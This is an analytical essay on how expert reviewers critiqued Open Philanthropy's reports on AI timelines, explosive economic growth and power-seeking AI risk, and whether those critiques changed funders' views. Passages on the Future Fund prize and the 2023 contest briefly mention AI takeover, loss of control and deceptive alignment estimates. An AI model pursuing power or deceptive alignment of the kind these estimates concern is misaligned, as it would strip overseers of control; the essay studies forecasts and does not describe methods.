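Kokotajlo thought the report was the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, and compared it to a real climate model in a field where other people were extrapolating temperature charts. But he objected to people averaging its answer with answers from other methods, as Davidson did, and thought they should change its inputs instead. For example, someone who believes that data will be the bottleneck can raise the initial requirement and then reduce it at the rate they expect data collection to improve. Kokotajlo's own inputs would have had a much lower initial requirement.

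### Would any of the anchors be enough?

Lin first questioned whether simply making the basic neural network designs of 2022 bigger would lead to AGI. Cotra's report had mentioned a theorem that a large enough network can approximate any function. Lin replied that the existence of a solution doesn't mean that training will find it. She argued that, in practice, training a plain feedforward network (one that passes its input straight through its layers) is close to fitting a linear model with a very large set of features. Such a network can learn from examples to add numbers of a given length and still fail on numbers one digit longer.

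A reader objected that Lin had analysed only feedforward networks, although other designs have memory and behave very differently. Lin agreed. She had wanted to remove one argument for scaling and to show how someone might establish limits for other designs, given a good enough theory of them. She had not argued that those designs couldn't scale. Her first point is therefore narrower than it looks, because the systems people expected to scale were not plain feedforward networks.

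Her other doubt was about the evolution anchor. Many people used it as a fallback, reasoning that if every cleverer method failed, developers could still find intelligence by searching as evolution did, once they could afford that much computation. Lin pointed out that somebody would have to specify which architectures to search. Nobody knew how to define a set large enough to include one that scales to AGI but small enough to search in the time available.

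Karnofsky gave the main defence of the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses he had heard about, but still valued the model for the limits it set on when AI might arrive. If Lin is right, the upper limit is much less secure. Sempere raised a related worry in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*. The anchor counts only the computation done by animals' brains, but evolution also needed a world for the animals to live in. Simulating one would take far more computation than storing text or running an Atari game, as Cotra had acknowledged.

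A reader of Lin's review partly answered both. The reader argued that natural environments rarely select for intelligence, so engineers who wanted it could evolve it far faster by setting up suitable challenges, forcing more mutation and using simple digital creatures. That could easily be true, but it would make evolution's computation a poor guide, in either direction, to how much computation AI would need.

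Kokotajlo thought Lin's critique was well written and important, but he disagreed with it and wasn't sure how to respond. He thought the dispute came down to how likely it is that the brain has a special architecture that is outside the current range of algorithms and that people wouldn't find by imitating evolution. He guessed that Lin would say about 50% and Cotra about 10%, and he thought his own estimate of 5% was generous. He attributed the gap to different intuitions and asked Lin if she agreed.

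The figure he gave Cotra matches the 10% probability she had assigned to all the anchors being too low. The effect of the disagreement can therefore be roughly estimated by assuming that transformative AI doesn't arrive this century if a special architecture is needed, and that the rest of the model stays the same.

| Chance that no anchor is enough | By 2031 | By 2052 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
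| 5% (Kokotajlo) | 11% | 53% | 84% |
| 10% (Cotra) | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| 50% (Lin, as Kokotajlo read her) | 6% | 28% | 44% |

Kokotajlo's disagreement with Cotra on this point hardly changes the forecast, so his much earlier dates must come from his other inputs. With Lin's 50%, transformative AI would more likely than not stay out of reach until after 2100. The assumption here is pessimistic, since people might discover the special architecture some other way, so her doubt would actually have a smaller effect.

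Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected AI sooner than Cotra did, rejected the whole approach in his essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He thought the amount of computation biology used to produce intelligence is a poor guide to how much engineers will need, because they will build it differently. Like Lin, he doubted the link between brains and machines, but he concluded that AI might need far less computation than the anchors imply, while Lin worried that no amount might be enough.

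### Cotra's revision in 2022

As far as the public record shows, Cotra did not publish a point-by-point reply like Carlsmith's. She discussed the model in interviews, including AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* (2021). *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022) describes how her views changed.

| Probability of transformative AI | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
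| 10% | by about 2032 | by about 2026 |
| 15% | by 2036 | by 2030 |
| 50% | by about 2050 | by about 2040 |
| 60% | by about 2064 | by about 2050 |

The 2020 column comes from the model, which Cotra says roughly matched her overall view at the time. The 2022 column is her overall view. Her probability that transformative AI arrives by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which she calculated implies evidence about three times as likely if it arrives by then as if it doesn't.

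She gave these reasons for earlier dates, roughly in order of importance:

- She lowered the bar for "transformative". She had pictured AI that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially in science. Now she thought it was enough to automate most of machine learning research, because the resulting AI could speed up the rest. If the field needs ten years to build an AI scientist and AI developers make it ten times as fast, it needs one.
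- She no longer thought that the first such systems had to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. That ability had been her main reason for expecting long training horizons.
- She added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second.
- She had extrapolated spending and research progress from past trends. But profitable AI would attract more investment, and early systems might do some of the research themselves.
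- Deep learning had not hit a wall, and progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected.
- She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by nearly ten times.

The last correction is the easiest to check. In the model, prices and algorithms together improve fourfold every two and a half years, so a factor of ten shifts the forecast by about four years, or less if spending is also growing.

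Two things pushed much more weakly in the other direction. Companies had made less commercial use of language models than she expected, and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper had shown that networks should get more training data than she had assumed. Her report had the data growing as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, but the paper found that it should grow in direct proportion.

One reader was puzzled that a more efficient way to train networks could make the forecast date later. This happens because Cotra bases the network's size on a comparison with the brain, and the new method needs more data to train a network of that size. If she had fixed the level of performance instead, the discovery would have made the date earlier. The reader thought it strange to give the brain comparison so much weight, a complaint close to Yudkowsky's.

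Another reader questioned the most important change. Automating AI research speeds it up many times over only if human labour is the bottleneck, and this reader thought the bottleneck was often computation. The reader pointed to several recent benchmark records that had come from combining fairly simple techniques with enormous amounts of computation.

Others noticed that Cotra's new numbers implied a nearly 4% chance of transformative AI in each year from 2036 to 2040, followed by 1% a year in the 2040s. She replied that some drop made sense, because spending could not keep growing so fast once training runs cost tens of billions of dollars. The reader who had raised the point answered that she would have to be very sure the slowdown would come right around 2040.

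Cotra credited none of her stated reasons to Roodman or Lin. She thanked Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano for discussing the lower bar with her, Shulman and Kokotajlo for discussing short horizons, and Shulman again for raising the point about investment, which Davidson then researched. Kokotajlo had volunteered his comments on her report, unlike his review of Carlsmith's. Cotra grew more confident that deep learning would keep scaling, the opposite of what Lin had recommended. She didn't address Roodman's question about averaging, but the new language-model anchor shows one advantage of her method, which let her add a hypothesis requiring less compute and give it some weight without having to reconcile it with the others.

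Cotra acknowledged that the criticism she heard might have been lopsided. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long, and hardly anyone had told her they were too short, though she thought most economists and machine learning researchers would have. Most of her friends expected AI soon, and she was less curious about the other side's objections than she thought she should be. She also suspected a bias the other way, since a big change of mind would make her earlier forecast look unreasonable. Lin had finished a review arguing for more doubt about scaling four months before Cotra published these remarks.

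## What did academics make of the priors and growth reports?

Cotra had heard little from sceptical economists, but several criticised Davidson's growth report in detail. The probability specialists who reviewed his report on priors mostly objected to the form of his estimate. Two of the three economists who read the final growth report thought its main conclusion was too high.

### How Davidson got to 8%

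Semi-informative priors start from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that something will happen next time, given only how often it has happened before. Suppose a cook tries a recipe three times and fails each time. The rule adds two imaginary attempts, one success and one failure, for a total of one success in five attempts, so the chance of success next time is 1 in 5. After *n* failures it is 1 in *n* + 2.

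Davidson first counted each year since 1956, when the field of AI began, as a failed attempt to build AGI. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance of failing for another 16 years is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which cancels to 65/81, or about 80%. That leaves about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson thought this was too high, because the rule also implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The 91% figure assumes that one attempt lasts a year. It falls to 83% if an attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month.

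He therefore replaced the rule's hidden assumptions with four inputs that readers can choose for themselves:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first attempt, before any failures.
- The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower that chance.
- The start time is when serious effort began.
- The trial definition is what counts as one attempt, such as a year of work or a given increase in computing power.

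With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/*N*, the chance of success after *n* failures is 1/(*N* + *n*). Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. Davidson's central choice for *N* was 300, which gives an even chance of success within the first 299 years. Sixty-four years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 1 − 363/379, or 4.2%. Starting from 1/100 gives 8.9%, and 1/1,000 gives 1.5%. The result therefore depends much more on the starting guess than on the field's failure so far.

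Davidson based that guess on four reference classes. One was ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build, for which he listed 11 examples with a median completion time of 75 years. Another was technology that transforms work and society, which appears much more rarely. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought reasonable people could differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three.

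He then tried counting attempts by researcher-years and by computation. Both were growing quickly, so he expected more attempts before 2036, and his central estimates rose to 8% and 15%. He gave each of the three ways of counting 30% of the initial weight and reserved 10% for AGI being impossible. With those weights, 4%, 8% and 15% average about 8%, the same as his published figure. His calculation also adjusted the weights for the failures so far and allowed a 15% chance that the relevant effort began only in 2000.

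### Is one number the right kind of answer?

Alan Hájek, a philosopher who works on probability, and Jeremy Strasser reviewed a draft that gave a probability of 7.3%. They thought that including the decimal place hid how vague the question was and how many arbitrary choices Davidson had made. They wanted a wider range, and suggested that the evidence might not justify a precise probability at all.

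A range can mean that one reasonable person may believe exactly 3% and another exactly 12%, whereas an imprecise probability means that a single person's belief covers the whole range. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2036. Someone who believes exactly 8% should buy it for less than $8 and sell it for more. Someone whose belief covers Davidson's whole range, from 1% to 18%, might buy only below $1, sell only above $18, and refuse to trade in between.

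The published report dropped the decimal place, but it still combines everything into one probability. Davidson defended using a single probability most fully in his reply to Joe Halpern, a computer scientist who made a similar objection.

Halpern called Davidson's report the most serious attempt to estimate the date of AGI that he had seen. He thought its estimate was as reasonable as any other if the goal was a single number, but he wouldn't bet money on it. He was uncomfortable with using one probability measure because it gives heads a 50% chance both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin nobody knows anything about. He preferred a set of probability measures, each weighted by how much confidence it deserves, and a decision rule that uses the weights.

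His preferred rule minimises weighted regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best available one. Davidson worked through an example in his reply:

| Choice | Value if AGI comes soon | Value if AGI is distant |
|---|---|---|
| Not investing in safety research | 1 | 1 |
| Investing in safety research | 3 | 0 |

Suppose there are five equally credible views, and only one of them holds that AGI is near. Investing has an expected value of 3/5, against 1 for not investing, so maximising expected value means not investing. But investing can cause a regret of at most 1, while not investing can cause a regret of 2, so Halpern's rule recommends investing. If the view that AGI is near deserves less than half the weight of each of the others, the weighted regret of not investing falls below 1, and both rules recommend not investing.

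Davidson accepted that combining the probabilities is a choice, and that it suits expected value better than some other decision rules. He had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, so he left comparing the rules to future work, which would require a list of possible actions and their value for each date of AGI. This seems a fair reason for the report to stop where it did, but the 8% figure isn't enough for a cautious funder to decide what to do.

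Halpern also worried about changes over time. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, he argued, the probabilities have to change after each one. He worried too about considerations nobody had thought of, such as a government hostile to AI research coming to power or a country attacking a rival that seemed close to success. Davidson agreed that the report probably left out such unknowns and said readers should treat it as one perspective. Later, answering a forum critic who thought these reviews should have influenced funders, he pointed out that Halpern, Hájek and Strasser had questioned the precision of the estimate and hadn't said whether it was too high or too low.

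### Hanson's problem with the early years

The economist Robin Hanson feared that the framework "abstracts too much from important details", especially for the early part of the forecast. The model's probability curve declines from the start, but the true curve might peak some way in the future. If so, the error would distort the lowest percentiles, including the estimate of 8% by 2036, more than the median.

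Suppose two people both think there is an even chance of AGI within 100 years. One thinks the chance is the same in every year until AGI arrives. The other's probabilities follow a bell curve centred 100 years from now, with a standard deviation of 30 years. The first person gives AGI about a 10% chance of arriving in the next 16 years, and the second gives it 0.3%.

Davidson's report addresses part of this. He tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, so that success is very unlikely at first, becomes more likely, and then slowly becomes less likely. After a few decades, the yearly chances were within a factor of two of those in the simple model, because these models don't assume any knowledge of how many steps remained in 2020, and there might have been only one. He also admitted that the framework's near-term probabilities were too high for anyone who takes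 account of how far the best systems then were from AGI.

Hanson was right about the weakness, but correcting it requires evidence about where the hump is, which Davidson had deliberately excluded. In *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Hanson also contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear in the introduction, with papers that scatter them throughout, presumably as a criticism of Davidson.

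### The argument for explosive growth

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, compares two trends. Income per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. But world economic growth has sped up over the past 10,000 years. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%. A simple curve fitted to the longer series reaches infinite output by 2047.

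Davidson didn't trust that curve on its own and looked for the mechanism behind it. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can build a copy of every factory and double its output. If it also doubles its technology, output more than doubles, because any number of factories can use the same idea at once. Before about 1880, greater output allowed larger populations, which had more ideas, and those ideas raised output further, so growth accelerated. Then people in richer countries began having fewer children as they became wealthier, so greater output no longer led to larger populations, and growth settled at a steady rate.

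AI that can replace human workers would restore the loop, because an economy can spend its output on more AI systems. Davidson emphasised that this AI would have to do most jobs, including advanced research, starting businesses and running factories. Many standard growth models predict explosive growth under that assumption.

His estimate of about 30% by 2100 starts from his 45% chance that AI will be able to do any remote worker's job by 2080. He gave an 80% chance that such AI would tend to cause explosive growth and a 75% chance that no unexpected bottleneck would prevent it, which multiplies out to 27%. A 2% chance of explosive growth without such AI adds about one point. He noted that if he had estimated the 80% and 75% steps together, he would have said 75% instead of 60%.

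Experts were much more sceptical. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every expert was at least 90% sure that growth in income per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. He pointed out that the survey had shown them growth rates only for the 20th century and hadn't mentioned AI. Three academic economists then reviewed the final report, which covered both AI and growth before the 20th century.

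### Jones on bottlenecks

Ben Jones praised the report as balanced and clear but thought it gave 30% growth much too high a probability. He objected first to the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and so might again, because that ratio depends on a very uncertain starting point. If ancient growth was 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. Historically, growth has risen by about three percentage points, but never by anything close to 30.

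Jones then calculated that 25 years of such growth would make people about 1,000 times richer (the figure is closer to 700). Americans today have about 100 times the income needed to avoid starvation. New technology on that scale would require replacing most existing equipment, and the equipment's owners and workers with outdated skills would try to stop it. Most people already live in countries that don't fully use available technology.

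His main objection was that growth is limited by whatever the economy is worst at. In 2018, one farmer with a single combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours. Because farming became so productive, food became cheap and agriculture shrank from about half of the American economy to about 2%. Computing power per dollar grew by more than 30% a year, but overall productivity growth if anything slowed. Even automating a task completely may not help much, since adding more self-driving cars doesn't get anyone across town faster. Research also has bottlenecks. For example, an AI with a new theory of physics might have to wait years for a bigger particle collider to test it.

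Davidson agreed to put less weight on the tenfold argument but still gave it some, because an economist in 1600 who reasoned as Jones did would have ruled out the 3% growth that later happened. He also suggested ways for output to rise without much new infrastructure. If everyone consumed as much as people who spend $1 million a year, average income would rise a hundredfold, which would take about 18 years at 30% annual growth. AI could also provide expert medical, legal and business advice, or guide plumbers and factory workers as they work.

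Jones replied that the first suggestion was about poor countries catching up with rich ones. Corruption, conflict and weak property rights slow that process, Jones argued, and Davidson hadn't explained how AI would fix them. Davidson answered that differences in skill explain part of the income gap, since skilled migrants to poor countries earn nearly as much as they would in rich ones.

Their most precise disagreement was over how much output would grow if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks. Jones said 50%, and Davidson said it would quadruple. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can use more of one thing in place of another. In the formula that Davidson's figure implies, the results are:

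| Elasticity of substitution | Output is multiplied by | Years of 30% growth this would provide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (matches Jones's answer) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 0.67 (Davidson's value) | 4 | 5.3 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 10.6 |

Even with Davidson's number, automating half the economy would produce only about five years of explosive growth. His case for a longer period depends on AI automating the remaining tasks or inventing things people value enough to buy, such as treatments that greatly extend life.

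By the end, Jones and Davidson were closer to agreement than their first statements suggest. Jones conceded that his figure of 25 years was arbitrary and that a limited period of 30% growth, such as a decade, seemed more plausible. Davidson agreed that bottlenecks would eventually slow growth and that 30% growth becomes less plausible the longer it has to last. He also agreed that political resistance could cause long delays, but thought that one region allowing automation would be enough, because other regions would copy it or be outgrown.

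Jones objected to the conclusion, and his objection bears on the part of the estimate Davidson had studied least. Davidson wrote that he had done very little research on unexpected bottlenecks before giving them a 25% chance of preventing explosive growth. If that chance were 90%, Davidson's 27% estimate would fall to less than 4%.

### Vollrath on demand

Dietrich Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth in world output at "Like 0% low", the lowest known estimate among the growth reviewers. The form asked for the chance given AI that could replace people at every task, so Davidson's comparable figure is about 60%, not 30%.

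Vollrath thought Davidson was too quick to infer output growth from productivity growth. Suppose productivity grows by 30% a year and wages rise only a third as fast. Wages would then double about every seven years, and someone who started work at 21 would be four times richer by 35, even without a promotion. Such a person might retire, work 15 hours a week or take every other year off. If people cut back on work and investment as fast as productivity rises, total output needn't grow at all.

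His other argument was close to Jones's, though he based it on what people want to buy. If productivity in making one product grows by 50% a year and in another by 10%, the first gets so cheap that people spend less and less on it, since a household only wants so many refrigerators. Average growth therefore falls towards 10%. Vollrath thought growth could stay high if AI improved every product quickly or if entirely new products kept attracting spending.

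Davidson answered that average world income was about a sixth of the American average, so output could grow sixfold before most people had as much as Americans do. Vollrath called global inequality a good counterargument, but noted that 30% growth would soon make everyone rich enough for his objection to apply. At that rate, a sixfold rise takes about seven years. He was less impressed by comparisons with today's billionaires, because Jeff Bezos doesn't own 60,000 times as many refrigerators as Vollrath does, and much of what very rich people buy is expensive because it takes a lot of labour to make. He accepted Davidson's point that countries competing for military power might spend more on weapons as they got better at making them.

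Vollrath put the chance of explosive growth in productivity at about 20%. A funder worried about AI's effects might care more about this estimate than about his zero for explosive growth in world output, because a world where machines can do almost everything and people choose to work less would still be transformed. His objection therefore applies to Davidson's conclusion, which is defined in terms of world output, and weakens the broader case for expecting radical change much less.

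He also thought the report treated acceleration as the default and made sceptics argue against it. He joked that, by the same logic, his daughter's growth in her first year implied that she would weigh 2.7 billion pounds at 18. Davidson said he had meant to present both trends as possible defaults, and he edited the abstract to make this clearer.

### The other reviewers of the growth report

The third economist, Paul Gaggl, agreed that very fast growth was possible but doubted that it could last. This barely conflicts with the report, which expects growth to accelerate only for a time and then slow as it meets physical limits.

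Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ege Erdil found little to disagree with. Erdil was a forecaster, and neither was reviewing as an academic specialist in growth. Erdil later co-wrote a longer study of the same question, *Epoch AI's Explosive Growth from AI*, which put the odds of explosive growth this century at about even. Open Philanthropy helped pay for that study, and Davidson commented on it.

Among the reviewers of earlier drafts, Anton Korinek had the most visible effect on the text. He began his *Comments on GWP Growth* by asking what exactly was supposed to grow. World output counts what people consume and invest in. If AI systems used more and more energy and computing for their own purposes, much of that activity wouldn't count, and it could even make people poorer by raising energy prices.

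He illustrated this with two islands, one inhabited by humans who sell oil and the other by AIs who sell services. The AIs' technology doubles every year, but their services are only a small part of what the humans buy. Human output rises modestly while the AI economy nearly doubles each year. Korinek considered this one of the central scenarios, so he thought AI might transform the world without explosive growth in Davidson's sense. Davidson later told Jones that he wanted to distinguish more clearly between human output and AI output, and credited Korinek's review. The published definition still uses world output.

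Korinek also warned against extrapolating from patterns that nobody fully understands. Living things stayed single-celled for billions of years and then grew to the size of dinosaurs, and extending that trend would predict animals tall enough to reach the moon. He wanted some weight on the possibility that none of the existing growth models would hold. Davidson agreed and revised the report to say that all of them might omit something important. He also adopted Korinek's more general way of stating the central condition, which is that there are increasing returns to everything an economy can accumulate, with labour as only one example.

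Korinek and Vollrath both questioned Davidson's supporting argument that steady exponential growth is suspicious because most models produce it only when some parameter has exactly the right value. Korinek replied that every theory with predictive power, including Newton's physics, restricts the world in some way. Vollrath thought the argument applied mainly to older models that economists no longer used much. Davidson kept the argument, relying partly on a 2007 proof by Jakub Growiec, who also reviewed the draft, but said the argument was not a core part of his case.

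Ben Garfinkel, who also read a draft, had studied whether growth was already accelerating before the industrial revolution. Davidson's check suggested it was, but Garfinkel's longer analysis had reached a different conclusion. Davidson didn't try to settle the question, and the published report lists it as a subject for further research.

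## Did the reviews change how much the reports were relied on?

Davidson reworded parts of the growth report after Korinek and Vollrath commented on it, but he kept its main conclusion. Reviews could also have had less visible effects on what the funder's staff believed, which projects got money, or how other researchers used the reports. People close to Open Philanthropy argued about this in 2021–22 and again at the end of 2025.

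Carlsmith and Cotra seem to have learned more from colleagues and events than from the published reviews. Carlsmith didn't explain why he doubled his estimate, and Cotra credited neither Roodman nor Lin when she brought her forecast forward by about ten years. The next large correction to her model came from Davidson's 2023 report on takeoff speeds, which added the possibility that AI systems would speed up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. An engineer on Davidson's project recalled that the basic model was in a spreadsheet by December 2021, so Open Philanthropy's staff were working on this gap in her model within about a year of Cotra's draft.

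### Karnofsky's verdict on the reviews

Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that the "most important century" hypothesis had survived, before the reviews of Carlsmith's report on power-seeking were public. His conclusion covers the reviews of Cotra and Davidson, which he linked in a footnote. He acknowledged that some of these reviews had "significant points of disagreement", but he didn't think any report had contradicted a clear consensus of experts or of the literature. That standard is easy to meet, since he says in the same post that no field of experts studies these questions.

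He also drew only modest conclusions from Davidson's reports. He concluded from the one on priors that AI research is young, investment is growing fast, and nobody should be too surprised if transformative AI comes soon. He concluded from the growth report that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. Neither conclusion depends on the 8% or the 30% being right.

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He did not say how he weighted his sources, but giving Cotra's model four times the weight of Davidson's priors yields 68% by 2100 (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%). That roughly matches his figure without any discount for the reviewers' criticisms, though he may have reached it quite differently.

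The blogger nostalgebraist, who had already criticised Cotra's model, raised this question in 2022, when the FTX Future Fund offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. Nostalgebraist thought all three reviews of the priors report were so negative that anyone who agreed with them would not use the report to make decisions the way Karnofsky did. Nostalgebraist thought the same of the reviews by two of the three academic economists who read the final growth report. The reviews of Cotra's model were mostly milder.

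Nostalgebraist complained that nobody had told outsiders why these reviews hadn't persuaded the funders. Karnofsky had worried that the best critics might find the subject too silly to engage with. Such people would be the least likely to enter a contest if every earlier attempt at persuasion seemed to have failed and they had to guess where the real disagreement was. Nostalgebraist was discouraged by this too, and would have been more likely to enter with a better idea of what the judges' views depended on.

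Davidson replied that he had published a response to every review, and asked what further explanation nostalgebraist wanted. He thought the reviews were more positive than the selected quotations suggested, and that those by Halpern, Hájek and Strasser were mostly about precision. He found the reviews useful because he and his colleagues might have been missing some large consideration altogether before them, whereas afterwards they knew that some experts still disagreed, and why.

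Nostalgebraist's description of the reviews as "strongly negative" fits some better than others. Hanson's objection counts against Karnofsky's use of the priors report, because Hanson distrusted the early part of the curve, which is where the 8% by 2036 comes from. Halpern's objection probably doesn't. In the example that Davidson worked through, Halpern's decision rule recommends investing in safety research where maximizing expected value does not, so a funder who agreed with Halpern might have spent more on AI. Hájek and Strasser wanted a wider range, which gives a funder no reason to spend more or less on AI.

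Davidson acknowledged that Jones and Vollrath disagreed with the growth report's conclusion itself, so his point about precision addresses only part of the criticism.

Davidson, as a report author, discussed the reviews at length. The people who decided what to fund said much less about them. Karnofsky, for example, covered the reviewers' disagreements in one bracketed sentence.

Davidson's claim about missing considerations has some support. Korinek showed him that human output and AI output could grow at very different rates, and Davidson wanted to emphasize this more afterwards. But reviews can't establish that nothing else is missing. Astral Codex Ten attributes Cotra's late date mainly to her low estimate of algorithmic progress. The critics it credits with doubting that estimate, nostalgebraist and Marius Hobbhahn, were not commissioned reviewers.

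### What the Future Fund made of Carlsmith's reviews

The prize contest is the best evidence of how much the reviews influenced a particular funder. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) published the fund's probabilities and offered $500,000 for analysis that moved one of them past a set threshold. The fund estimated a 15% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, humanity would go extinct or lose most of its potential because it lost control of AGI. For that estimate, the thresholds were below 7% or above 35%.

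Beckstead oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on long-term risks before joining the fund. He found Carlsmith's probabilities reasonable, though he thought the total was perhaps somewhat low. He added that the reviews of Carlsmith's report had been helpful to varying degrees but would not have won large prizes.

The reviewers' own numbers show how much disagreement Beckstead was passing over. Leaving out the timelines premise gives each reviewer's estimate of the risk if APS systems become feasible by 2070, which is close to the fund's question. Of the ten reviews public at the time, six imply a risk below 7% (Thorstad, Garfinkel, Aschenbrenner, Tarsney and both anonymous reviewers) and two imply more than 35% (Kokotajlo and Soares). If Beckstead had come to agree with any of those eight, the fund's probability would have crossed a threshold worth $500,000. Only Nanda, at 14%, and Wallace,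 at 17%, were close to the fund's estimate. Aschenbrenner's answers imply about 2%, although he helped write the announcement.

The fund did not necessarily ignore the reviews. Someone who took all ten seriously could easily have stayed at 15%, since the reviewers' median estimate is about 4.5% and their mean about 19%. But no single reviewer had persuaded Beckstead, and he did not say which arguments had been helpful.

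FTX collapsed two months later, and Beckstead, who had resigned, told entrants that they would probably never be paid. He suggested submitting their work to a contest Open Philanthropy was planning for 2023.

### Did Cotra's and Carlsmith's numbers steer the money?

Yudkowsky reopened the question on 20 December 2025 in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He charged that Open Philanthropy had held bad beliefs, that these controlled its funding, and that it had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His examples were Cotra's median of about 30 years and Carlsmith's 5%. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that the two reports were representative, and that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, should expect funding decisions to be based on roughly those premises.

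He invited counterexamples, but they had to show that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, someone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of doom had controlled substantial funding, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such a view. Internal debate, invitations to give talks and forum posts by mid-level staff did not count. He thought that public concessions, such as a 10% chance of AGI by 2036, had done harm. He compared them to a man in an expensive suit on a sinking ship telling passengers heading for the lifeboats that there is a 10% chance of sinking within the week.

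In the discussion that followed, Shah accepted the rough numbers, writing that if one had to ascribe beliefs to Open Philanthropy in about 2020, they would be a median timeline of 30 years and a 10% chance of ruin. He had some non-public knowledge of this. But he didn't think these beliefs had made much difference to grants for technical research. He argued that people almost always want to act on the possibility that AI will come soon and be dangerous, because those are the cases they can most easily influence.

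To illustrate his argument, suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that AI arrives soon. The funder also thinks a grant aimed at early arrival would do eight times as much good if AI arrives soon as a grant aimed at later arrival would do if AI arrives later.

| Chance that AI comes soon | Value of a grant aimed at early AI | Value of a grant aimed at later AI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.9 |
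| 20% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 3.2 | 0.6 |

The early grant is the better choice whenever the chance is above one in nine, so a review that moved the funder's estimate from 20% to 15%, or to 40%, would not change which project it chose. The factor of eight is invented, and with a smaller one the probability matters more. The probability of transformative AI also matters when the funder decides how much to spend on AI overall rather than on, say, farm animal welfare.

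Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who knew the staff well, made a similar argument. He thought most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky's two numbers. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky gave AGI more than a 10% chance of arriving before 2036, and wrote that AI would probably have been a focus area anyway but that this belief was important for ranking it so high.

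That post is older than all four reports, so neither they nor their reviewers can have produced the belief that Karnofsky said mattered most for priorities. In 2021, after the reports and most of the reviews, his figure for 2036 was still "more than 10%". The same probability now covered 15 years instead of 20, so he had become somewhat more confident.

Karnofsky defended the record in the thread. He had overseen the AI work from 2016 to 2022 and had spent much time asking what Open Philanthropy should do if only ten, five or three years remained. A 10–50% chance of AGI by 2036 had felt to him like plenty to justify urgency. He also denied that bad predictions had to mean bad decisions, comparing himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy or sell and how to hedge, without working out a full price forecast. He recalled that people with the shortest timelines had wanted more money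 for alignment research, less effort on policy, and a general push to distribute money quickly. He still thought following their advice would often have been worse.

He now put the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 at more than 50%, and conceded that in an earlier public exchange Kokotajlo had been more correct than he was.

The evidence against Yudkowsky's claim is stronger for Carlsmith's report than for Cotra's. Carlsmith had raised his estimate from 5% to above 10% by May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. In August 2022 Karnofsky wrote publicly that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10% or over 90%. Shlegeris had thought the 5% estimate silly at the time, and believed that most staff who made grants because of AI risk had higher estimates. Another participant, who had little inside knowledge, doubted that the report had ever been very influential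 inside Open Philanthropy, and guessed that pushback from so many sides would have lowered its standing there. That guess is the only remark in the discussion about how the reviews affected the funder's beliefs.

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. Another participant remembered a private talk in 2018 at which two of Open Philanthropy's close advisers took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared drawing others into AI who would miss the danger. If this is right, the published reports never fully described what the funder's circle believed, and reviewers were criticising only the published part.

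Yudkowsky wasn't satisfied with the argument about early AI. He thought that a funder who says "this is probably many years out, but just in case" gets papers that do more harm than good, partly because of who applies and partly because researchers know who pays them. Shah had already addressed the second worry. When he was a grantee, staff had refused to tell him their beliefs so that grantees would not adapt to them, which he found frustrating. He admitted that researchers might have conformed anyway. Staff had apparently told Yudkowsky what premises to address, which is hard to reconcile with Shah's experience, though perhaps different staff behaved differently.

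Yudkowsky extended the suspicion to paid critics, saying that superforecasters might have sensed that the funder wanted reassuring disagreement. He also pointed out that Open Philanthropy's own 2023 contest had rewarded arguments for later AI and lower risk. He was largely right about the prizes. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament, which it called the best recent challenge to its worldview. The two first prizes, of $50,000 each, went to an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years and to one attacking an argument for sudden misalignment. A second prize went to an essay that put the probability of deceptive alignment below 1%. Readers asked afterwards whether any entry had changed a judge's mind, and one thought that Open Philanthropy seemed to be growing less worried just as the danger became urgent.

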